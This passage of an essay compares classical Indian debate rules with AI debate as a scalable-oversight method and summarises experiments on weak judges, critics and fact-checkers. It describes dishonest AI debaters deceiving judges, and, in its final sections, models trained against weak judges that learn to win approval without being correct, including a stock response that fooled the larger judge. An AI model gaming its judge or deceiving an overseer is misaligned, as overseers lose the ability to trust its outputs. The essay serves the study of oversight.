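6. The opponent answers that the proponent did the same at step 3.

Vātsyāyana concluded that neither man had proved anything, and that by the end both were also guilty of repetition. At step 3 the proponent should have answered the objection. If an effort only reveals a sound, something must have been hiding it before, and he could have argued that nothing was hiding it.

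A judge who didn't know the rule would hear two men accusing each other of the same thing. He might call it a draw or favour whoever spoke last. He would also miss that, as Prets points out, the opponent could have won at step 4 by naming the fault the proponent had just committed.

The judge also has to know which school's rules apply. The *Upāyahṛdaya*, an early Buddhist manual that survives in Chinese, contains a similar exchange about whether the self is eternal, but the objector wins because his kind of rejoinder is valid under the manual's rules.

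Accusing an opponent of a fault he hasn't committed is also a point of defeat. *Indian Logic Part 03* calls this "hardly a logical point", but it matters a great deal to a judge. When one debater accuses the other of changing his reason, one of them has committed a fault, and a judge who doesn't know what counts as a change can't tell which. Udayana made the judge's task a little easier by sorting the twenty-two points into four groups. Sudo describes these as faults that never happen, faults that could happen but nobody points out, faults a debater should point out, and faults that belong to the end of the debate.

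### Losing with the right answer

The man who saw smoke may have been right about the fire, but he loses if his opponent points out that he changed his reason. Similarly, the opponent in the debate about sound could have won at step 4 with a thesis that Nyāya philosophers themselves considered false, since they believed that sound is not eternal.

Dharmakīrti brought the verdict closer to the truth by reducing the list to two faults. The proponent's fault is failing to state what a proof requires, and the opponent's is failing to point out a real flaw. According to Sasaki, neither fault alone is enough for defeat. To win, a proponent has to make the truth clear and an opponent has to remove a misunderstanding. A debate could still end without a winner even when the proof was correct, as in the case of the unanswered objection.

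Ruling on faults still has advantages. Anyone with the list of faults and a record of the speeches can check the ruling, and the loser can return with a better argument, since the judge has found only that he argued badly. Such a ruling is less satisfactory when someone means to act on it. If the debate is about whether there is a fire on a mountain, for example, a ruling that one side argued badly doesn't establish whether to send men with water.

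In AI debate, a verdict against the correct answer counts as an error, however badly the honest debater argued. But the quality of the argument still matters a good deal. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' mistakes and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

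The judge's instructions may also mix the two standards. Under one prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges must decide which debater presents "the more convincing case", but must also ask questions that help determine the truth. The two standards usually favor the same debater, but they conflict when an honest debater cites nothing and a dishonest one supports a falsehood with respectable sources.

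### Speaking so that nobody understands

A debater commits the fault of unintelligibility (*avijñātārtha*) if he states something three times and neither the assembly nor the opponent understands it. The rule makes the speaker responsible for being clear. The physician of the *Carakasaṃhitā*, with his tangled sentences, would have risked breaking it. A companion rule requires the opponent to be able to restate what the assembly has understood, which protects speakers from opponents who pretend not to follow.

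Neither rule covers a statement that the opponent understands but the assembly doesn't. This is the main concern when the judge is weak and both debaters are strong. The speaker has committed no fault, because the opponent follows the argument, but the judge still has to decide about something he can't follow.

*Philosophy of Charaka-samhita* (Asokan, 2008) describes a rule in the *Carakasaṃhitā* under which a debater reaches a point of defeat if the assembly doesn't understand his argument, even if his opponent does. The members of this assembly are learned, so a physician can use the technical terms that a subject needs. With uneducated listeners, the same rule would also defeat many good arguments.

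Suppose a weak judge hears 100 debates. In 70 he can follow the honest side and decides correctly. In the other 30, the true answer needs an argument he can't follow, while the false one has a simple argument. If he tosses a coin in those 30, he gets about 85 right overall. If he rules against whichever side he can't understand, he gets only 70 right, and every mistake rewards a false answer for having a simple argument. In training, those mistakes would teach the debaters to prefer simple answers to true ones.

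The rule that obscure arguments lose would also do some good, because it gives an honest debater a reason to look for a simpler explanation, and often there is one. The number of true arguments that nobody could simplify for the judge therefore matters more than the number he fails to follow at first. The rule doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the judge may understand every step without being able to tell which one is false.

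A third option is to let the judge decline to decide. In the example he would then give 70 verdicts, all correct. Khan and colleagues found some support for this when their human judges stated how confident they were. After debates in which the judges asked no questions, leaving out verdicts given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the debated questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. However, this works only if the judge knows when he hasn't understood, and a simple false argument may leave him confident.

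### Quotations the judge can trust

In the reading experiments, software did some of the work that Varadarāja expected of a judge versed in both doctrines. When a debater in Khan and colleagues' experiment quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% of the time without any help.

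These two figures don't show how much the verification contributed, since the first group also heard the arguments. But Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer was correct, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to find out.

Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the story. A character may say "I never left the ship" while lying to the police, and the quotation will still pass verification. The opponent has to supply the context but has little space to do so. Under Michael and colleagues' limits, the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

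The method also needs an agreed text. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates might use simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They are less sure about knowledge that a model learned in training and can't trace to a source. In the debate between the Buddhist and the Brahmin, a program could have confirmed that a line was in the Veda, but this would not have given the Buddhist any reason to believe it.

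Giving a judge all the evidence does not ensure that the judge checks it. Elasky and colleagues gave their AI judges the whole problem and the proposed answer, then reviewed transcripts to see whether the judges had checked the answer. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done so in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part. It had begun to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges checked at least 91% of the time after a full debate.

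Even if gpt-oss-20B had kept checking, it may have gained little from debate, because its critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The review of the programming problems was also small, covering only about twenty transcripts for each type of verdict.

Better instructions may not help much either. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024 that giving AI judges worked examples or having them reason step by step had little effect on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge in one pairing a simpler prompt. The judge then scored higher after consultancy and about the same after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

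### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect from questions in preliminary runs with one AI model, and left them out of their main experiment. These results are surprising, because a judge knows what he is unsure about and can use questions to direct the debaters to it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, for example, the judge asks for specific evidence, looks for inconsistencies and requests clarification of ambiguous claims.

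The opponent may already be asking what the judge would have asked. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, which had no opponent, the judges' most common mistake was failing to get the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest side has an incentive to produce those quotations without being asked. When a judge does ask a question, both debaters learn what is troubling the judge, which helps the dishonest one prepare an answer too.

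Elasky and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdict after the opening statements matched the verdict after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. If later speeches rarely change the verdict, questions that steer those speeches can't change it much either. This explanation fits better when the judge can see the whole problem than when the story is hidden from the judge and a later speech may reveal a new passage.

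In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could end the debate when they chose, and this was a source of error. In 33% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

The scoring gave judges a good reason to continue. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time at that confidence, has an expected score of about −0.47 before any deduction for extra rounds. Another round that settled the question would raise this to about 0, a gain more than nine times the 0.05 penalty. Most rounds settle less than that, but a judge who has just changed sides has the most need to hear a reply. A protocol could require one more round whenever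 a judge changes sides, so that the judge wouldn't have to know when to stop.

### A fact-checker with few answers

Someone who can look things up can also help a judge. A small experiment in 2026 tested this with debates about three invented worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of the AI model Llama 3.3 70B had the description and debated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They debated each question three times, with three speeches a side. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't see the description.

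After reading the debate, the judge could ask a fact-checker, a third copy of the larger model, whether the text supported a particular statement. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
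| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. For the larger judge, two questions raised the number of wrong verdicts from about 6 in 318 debates to about 30. The smaller judge gave only about nine more wrong verdicts with one question than with none, which could be chance. The perfect score with twenty questions comes from 39 debates, and the error rate with no questions would produce fewer than one mistake in that many debates on average.

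About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a bad answer from the fact-checker. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker answered no when it should have answered "not addressed", which made an honest debater look unreliable.

The smaller judge was more often at fault itself. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a reason to believe the rest of what the debater said. A dishonest debater who expected such checks could fill its speeches with statements of this kind.

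The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any help, even though it knew nothing about these worlds. The dishonest debaters may have lied badly, or the correct answers may have sounded more plausible. The published results don't include accuracy for direct answering, which would show which explanation is right. The judge made so few mistakes that an unreliable fact-checker could do little except add new ones, so the same aid might be more useful in harder debates.

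The judge also chose what to check. Each debater could name one statement for the fact-checker, much as the charity's auditor led the judge to the false receipt. This might prevent most of the smaller judge's mistakes, but it would help the larger judge less, because an honest debater can still get a wrong answer from the fact-checker.

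## How much the judge's strength changes the verdict

In the fact-checker experiment, the smaller model made far more mistakes than the larger one, even before either could ask a question. It was clearly the worse judge, but its mistakes don't measure how much either model learned from the debate.

Comparing strong and weak judges can show which judges are most accurate, which gain the most from debate, and how capable a judge must be for debate to help at all. Suppose a pharmacist, a baker and a tourist who barely speaks the language judge debates about whether two drugs are safe to take together. The pharmacist is right 85% of the time alone and 88% after a debate. The baker improves from 50% to 70%, and the tourist stays at 50%. The pharmacist has the highest score, the baker gains the most, and the tourist is below the skill level at which debate begins to help. Supporters of AI debate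 can accept that stronger judges score higher, as long as weaker judges gain something and the minimum skill level is low enough for the judges they have in mind.

The debaters in the experiments described here were not trained on the judge's verdicts. They might find a judge's blind spot by chance, but they could not learn it from thousands of rewards.

### Judges who haven't read the text

The earliest results were discouraging. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a follow-up with two turns. In both, people argued for opposing answers in front of human judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The two-turn format left room for replies, so the lack of replies in the first study can't fully explain the results.

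A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people, and their judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy. When AI models did the arguing instead, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference well within chance. The AI consultants weren't good enough at defending wrong answers, so judges saw through them without an opponent's help. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever defends the wrong answer, and a weak judge can look competent when that skill is low.

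The human judges also differed in accuracy. None of them had read the stories, but the best two were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged. At the average accuracy of 84%, that would happen about once in 500 attempts. Luck may have played some part, since Michael and colleagues picked these two out because they did best, but the better half of the judges all reached at least 90%. Skill in weighing arguments seems to matter even among judges equally ignorant of the facts.

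Khan and colleagues ran similar debates before both people and AI models. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Direct answering | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges scored higher than AI judges throughout, but debate raised both groups' scores by 28 points. The human judges were much better at getting the truth out of a single consultant, which raised their score by 18 points and the AI judges' by only six. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups answered different sets of questions and the human judges had been screened. Khan and colleagues began with 30 and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. An AI judge that could read the story itself reached 92.5%, so debate made up for only part of what judges lost by not reading it.

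GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate AI judge, whichever debaters it judged. Khan and colleagues used it to test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They produced stronger debaters without training, for example by having one model generate up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the most convincing. They then rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

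As debaters became more persuasive, they gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer, and the judge became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, who advised the judge alone, made the judge less accurate, because those defending wrong answers improved faster than those defending correct ones. Debate therefore became more useful relative to a single adviser as the gap between adviser and judge widened. This is the most encouraging result for a weak judge in the early experiments. But the debaters were arguing about a text, and stronger debaters may only have been better at finding the sentence that answered the question.

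### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested this by including tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The nine tasks had 128 questions each. Three involved an article that only the debaters could read. Five covered subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, with no hidden material. One used images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process.

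The next table compares debate with direct answering for each judge, from weakest to strongest. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
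| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. A value of 0.037 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is weaker evidence when three other judges took the same test. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro probably responded to debate similarly.

When nothing was hidden from the judges, the weakest and the strongest both lost accuracy, presumably for different reasons. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters could add nothing to what it could work out alone, and one of them was arguing for the wrong answer. If this is right, debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments.

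Even the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sometimes failed to follow the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that it had decided wrongly even though nothing was hidden from it. Twelve were about logic puzzles built from statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The case for a weak judge assumes that such a refutation is easier to recognise than to find, but in those cases the judge read the refutation and still got the answer wrong.

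The other 12 debates used questions that invite common misconceptions, and the judge's reasoning contributed less to the mistakes. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that made its own answer right. Two mistakes followed poor arguments from the honest side, and in two more the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. One mistake was a logical error, and one debate was impossible to settle without outside information. A more capable judge might have avoided three or four of these mistakes, but the ambiguous questions would still have been ambiguous.

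Kenton and colleagues also suggest that their judges lacked practice at judging debates. Developers train and test language models mostly by asking them questions, so a model has far more experience answering questions than judging debates. A low score after debate may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the role. Some training as a judge might lower the minimum strength a model needs to benefit from debate, but they didn't test this.

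### Five pairs of debater and judge

By 2026 much stronger models were available, and Elasky and colleagues returned to the case where nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. In the contest problems, a program has to pass tests that the models can't see. In the puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

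One debater, the proposer, solves the problem, and a critic, which is the same model, agrees or disagrees. Each then writes two speeches, and the judge decides whether the proposed answer is correct. The critic doesn't have to oppose the proposer, and both can be right, so the exchange is less adversarial than the debates of Irving and colleagues.

The last column of the table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy, in points that are each a hundredth of the scale. Macro-F1 averages a judge's scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

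| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
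| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Debate helped three of the judges. For the other two, the changes were no larger than chance would produce, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points. The size of the three judges' gains is also uncertain, especially on the puzzles, because there were few puzzles. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 23 points.

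The share of problems a judge can solve doesn't predict whether it gains from a debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while Qwen3-4B solved more than half of its programming problems and gained nothing. A judge therefore doesn't need to solve a problem to benefit from a debate about it. This is encouraging for the supervision of systems that can do things their supervisors can't.

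The puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so the scores of 12.5% and 52.0% aren't comparable and don't show that the less capable model made the better judge. Among the three judges of programming, the one that solved the most problems gained and the two that solved fewer did not. Three judges are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with a minimum threshold related to general ability. The gap between debater and judge explains less, since it was 8.5 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair, which gained, and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair, which didn't.

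Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved an answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B. None of these judges became much more likely to reject a correct answer.

Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve when it saw only the proposed answer, with no argument from either side. Seeing the critic's opening made it 33 points more likely to accept a correct answer. A weak judge can reject too many correct answers as well as accept too many wrong ones, and a critic who is free to agree can help with either error.

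### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check.

The first condition is about recognising a right answer, not producing one. All the debaters in the experiment were better at recognising. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems themselves could correctly assess 76–91% of proposed answers. This was true of both the successful and the failed pairs, so it can't explain the difference between them. The results matched how well the critic assessed answers compared with a judge who had seen only the proposed answer. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better. In the smaller Qwen pair it was ahead by only 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pair it was slightly behind, even though the critic's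 model was better at writing programs.

One of the programming problems illustrates the second condition. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which certain sizes add up to a requested total. The proposed program refused only totals smaller than the number of points, but this limit is too low, because with three points the smallest possible total is 5. Working alone, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had approved the program after running through the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case. In the debate, the critic stated the true minimum. The judge worked this out for itself, tried a case that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

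The gpt-oss judge received an equally useful hint about another program but failed to benefit from it. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero, although it misquoted the output as 0. The program printed 4, and the correct answer was 1. The judge wrote out a table of test cases, including one for zero, and wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for it. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

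That verdict looks like careful checking until someone compares it with the program, so it matters who decides whether a judge has checked. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning against a list of questions, and no person had yet tested how reliable its reviews were. Still, the drop in checking by the gpt-oss judge is large enough that it would remain even if the reviews contained a good deal of error. Qwen3-4B also checked less often with a critic, in 25–53% of its reviewed correct verdicts, compared with 61–67% without one.

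Checking can also go wrong. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them because it thought it had found a bug. The previous line of the program prevented that bug. The judge's instructions had told it to construct its own test, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent faults. Telling a judge to check isn't enough if it can't carry out the check. Kenton and colleagues saw a related effect in 2024. Where step-by-step reasoning made any difference to their judges, it tended to make them worse. They suspected that the judges' own reasoning crowded out better reasoning from the debaters.

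The evidence doesn't separate the two conditions, because in these five pairs they always held or failed together. The decisive case would be a judge that never checks but has an excellent critic, since it could score well by copying the critic's opinion. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. Copying would produce that result, but so would good checking that led the judge to agree.

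The researchers have since raised this possibility themselves in an online discussion of the results. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 47% when its critic was mistaken and 88% otherwise. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But if much of the gain does come from deference, it depends on the critic being honest. A judge that copies a reliable critic would also copy a deceptive one unless it could check the critic's claims.

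Elasky and colleagues call their diagnosis a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish a law. In their online summary, they say more simply that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, which varies with the subject. They have also added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The threshold is a useful description, but nobody can use it to predict the next case without knowing where it lies. The two conditions are more practical because a developer could test them before relying on debate. This would involve taking a few hundred problems with known answers, measuring whether the critic beats the judge, and reading some verdicts to see whether the judge checks.

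### The same debates before a stronger judge

Comparing different pairs mixes the judge's strength with everything else that differs between them. Elasky and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the judge. They took the programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, left every speech as it was, and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B. The table gives each judge's macro-F1.

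| What the judge saw | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| A full consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge was much better without a critic, but the two judges were practically equal when each had one. The weaker judge with a critic also beat the stronger judge without one, so on these problems, adding a critic improved the verdict more than replacing the judge with a model over three times the size.

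The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points for the weaker judge to 3.3 for the stronger. This is good evidence that weaker judges gain more from debate, as long as they have the minimum ability it requires. It also explains how a study with a strong judge can find almost no benefit from debate even if nothing is wrong with the debates.

Part of the difference came from the instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a concrete failure. The simpler prompt described earlier, which omits these warnings, roughly halved debate's advantage for the weaker judge and cut it to 1.9 points for the stronger one, a difference that could be due to chance. The weaker judge still gained more from debate, but the original prompt had exaggerated its need for a critic. No single prompt suited every judge, since the simpler one made the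 gpt-oss judge worse.

When two consultants each defended their own answer, Qwen3.5-35B did no better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B did about 5.6 points worse. A weak judge benefits from having someone examine the answer, whereas a second advocate only gives it more claims to accept.

### Debaters who may change their minds

In an ordinary AI debate, a model has to keep defending its answer even after finding an error in it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models concede. They selected 620 expert-level questions, drawn from three tests, that two AI advisers had answered differently, with one of them right. In the debates, each adviser defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the advisers looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After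 each turn an adviser could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns.

Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged the results. Jiang and colleagues also tested a condition in which the judge read both advisers' arguments but the advisers did not respond to each other. The table shows how often the judges were right, averaged over the three tests and both judges. The last column shows how often the better adviser was right at the start.

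| Advisers | Judge alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Cooperation | Better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Judges scored nearly 30 points higher with debate than they did alone, but most or all of that gain came from having two advisers' answers to choose between, one of which was always right. A judge who tossed a coin between them would score 50%. Judges did no better than that on average with debates, and they did better when they read two separate arguments instead. They may well have been too weak to judge debates on such hard questions.

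Cooperation helped more, but little of the gain came through the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. If the advisers still disagree at the end in 4% of cases, replacing a judge who tosses a coin with a perfect one would raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. The judge's small role here is close to the Nyāya philosophers' view that a truth-seeking debate needs no judge.

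Two sincere parties can also agree on a mistake, a weakness of cooperation that the Nyāya view leaves out. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Because average accuracy was 62.1% and so few disagreements were left unresolved, more than a third of the discussions must have ended with both advisers accepting a wrong answer or the judge approving one. GPT-4o switched especially readily, adopting the other adviser's answer in about 86% of its recorded moves and sometimes abandoning a correct one. The result therefore depended largely on how good Claude Sonnet 4 was, and with that pair the judges would have done better by always accepting Claude's answer.

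To test the effect of the judge's strength, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each test by how well they did alone. When the advisers cooperated instead of debating, the weakest judge gained 6.3 points, while the stronger judges lost 3.7 and 2.8 points. Apparently, a stronger judge can benefit from hearing opposing arguments, while a weak one does better when the advisers work out the answer together.

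This trend is based on a single pair of advisers and on small differences between judges. Working alone on one test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o-mini answered 24.6% of the questions correctly and Gemma-3-4B answered 26.2%. Yet cooperation beat debate by 3.6 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 15.9 points when Gemma was. Something other than the judges' strength must explain most of that difference.

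Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, and concede that neither method is safe otherwise. The assumption matters more for cooperation than for debate. If a dishonest adviser talks an honest one into a false answer, the judge will almost always approve it, because the judge almost never questions an agreement, whereas in a debate at least one side still has a reason to object.

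### How low the floor is

Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate in 2024 even when the debaters had read an article that it hadn't. Qwen3-4B gained nothing in 2026, although it could solve more than half of the problems it was judging. No single measure of ability separates these models from the ones that gained. The most informative signs are whether the judge can carry out the check that a critic suggests and whether it actually does so.

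The minimum strength a judge needs may also rise as debaters improve, because a stronger debater can give arguments that are harder to check. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared four contests between an overseer and a stronger system: debate, the party game Mafia, a wargame, and one about hidden flaws in computer code. When the gap in Elo rating was the same, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but in all four contests they succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

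This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. The information gap may explain the difference, because a better debater can make the judge's task easier by finding a better quotation, which any careful reader can use. But when the debaters' advantage lies in reasoning, a better argument may be one that the judge can't evaluate. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate when an article was hidden from them, and that the debaters' strength made little difference when nothing was hidden.

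Almost everything known about the floor comes from AI judges. The human judges in the Parrish, Michael and Khan experiments differed from the debaters mainly in what they had read. In the 2026 comparison by Carro and colleagues, people gained from debate, while an AI judge that began far ahead of them did not. It is still uncertain whether people have a floor on questions too hard for them to reason about. The final table groups the experiments by the kind of gap between debaters and judge.

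| Study | Gap | Judges | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Information | People | Judging without debate | No significant improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | Information | People | Consultancy | 84% against 74% with human debaters; 78% against 80% with AI debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | Information | People and AI models | Direct answering | People rose from 60% to 88%, AI models from 48% to 76% |
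| Kenton and colleagues | Information | Four AI models | Direct answering | All gained except the weakest |
| Kenton and colleagues | Ability | The same four, one of them equal to the debaters | Direct answering | One gained slightly, one showed no clear change, and the weakest and strongest did worse |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | Five AI models | Consultancy | Three gained 14.0 to 15.7 points of macro-F1; two gained nothing |
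| Elasky and colleagues | Ability, then none | Qwen3.5-35B, then Qwen3.5-122B, on the same debates | Consultancy | The gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ability | GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B | Debate | Cooperation reached 62.1% and debate 49.2% |
| Engels and colleagues | Ability | AI overseers | Three other contests at the same gap | Debate did best, but success fell as the overseen system grew stronger |

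## What happens when debaters are trained against a weak judge

The debaters in those comparisons had never learned from a judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the model learns to do more of whatever earns a reward. Suppose one wrong solution in a hundred ends with a confident claim to have double-checked the working, and the judge always accepts solutions that make this claim. In a test of 500 wrong solutions, this weakness would lead to about five mistakes. In training, those five would be the only wrong solutions rewarded, so the model would make the claim more often, until it might appear in nearly every solution. The judge would then be mistaken about most wrong solutions, even though the judge itself had not changed.

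*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures the effect of training against a weak judge without debate. A language model answered school mathematics problems and was rewarded by a judge that couldn't see the correct answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval wasn't inflated, so the problem lay in the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

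Testing a judge before using it in training may not reveal its weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored at once. Both kinds agreed with the larger model to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but they produced very different results when used to train other models. Models trained with the judges that scored at once earned higher and higher scores from those judges but lower and lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with the reasoning judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but by using a stock type of response that deceived it too. The scores looked excellent, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses.

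### Adding a critic

In their 2026 experiment with Alice and Bob, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent would prevent judge hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen (unchanging) judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run where they based the reward on the correct answer instead of the judge's verdict.

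In the simplest arrangement, the judge voted on Alice's solution alone. In the second, Bob criticised the solution before the judge voted. The table gives Alice's accuracy on problems she hadn't trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Holds for many steps |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

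Adding Bob recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers, but this is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the gain less important than what happened after accuracy peaked. To stop training at the peak, a developer needs the correct answers to measure accuracy, and a developer who needs a judge doesn't have them.

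The experiment measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict matches the truth and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. Suppose 100 of 200 solutions are right, and the judge approves 90 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is about 0.52. If Alice then learns to get 80 of the wrong ones approved, it drops to about 0.14. Her average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.85, although she solves no more problems. In the actual experiment, when there was no critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily and her own accuracy began to decline. With Bob as the critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

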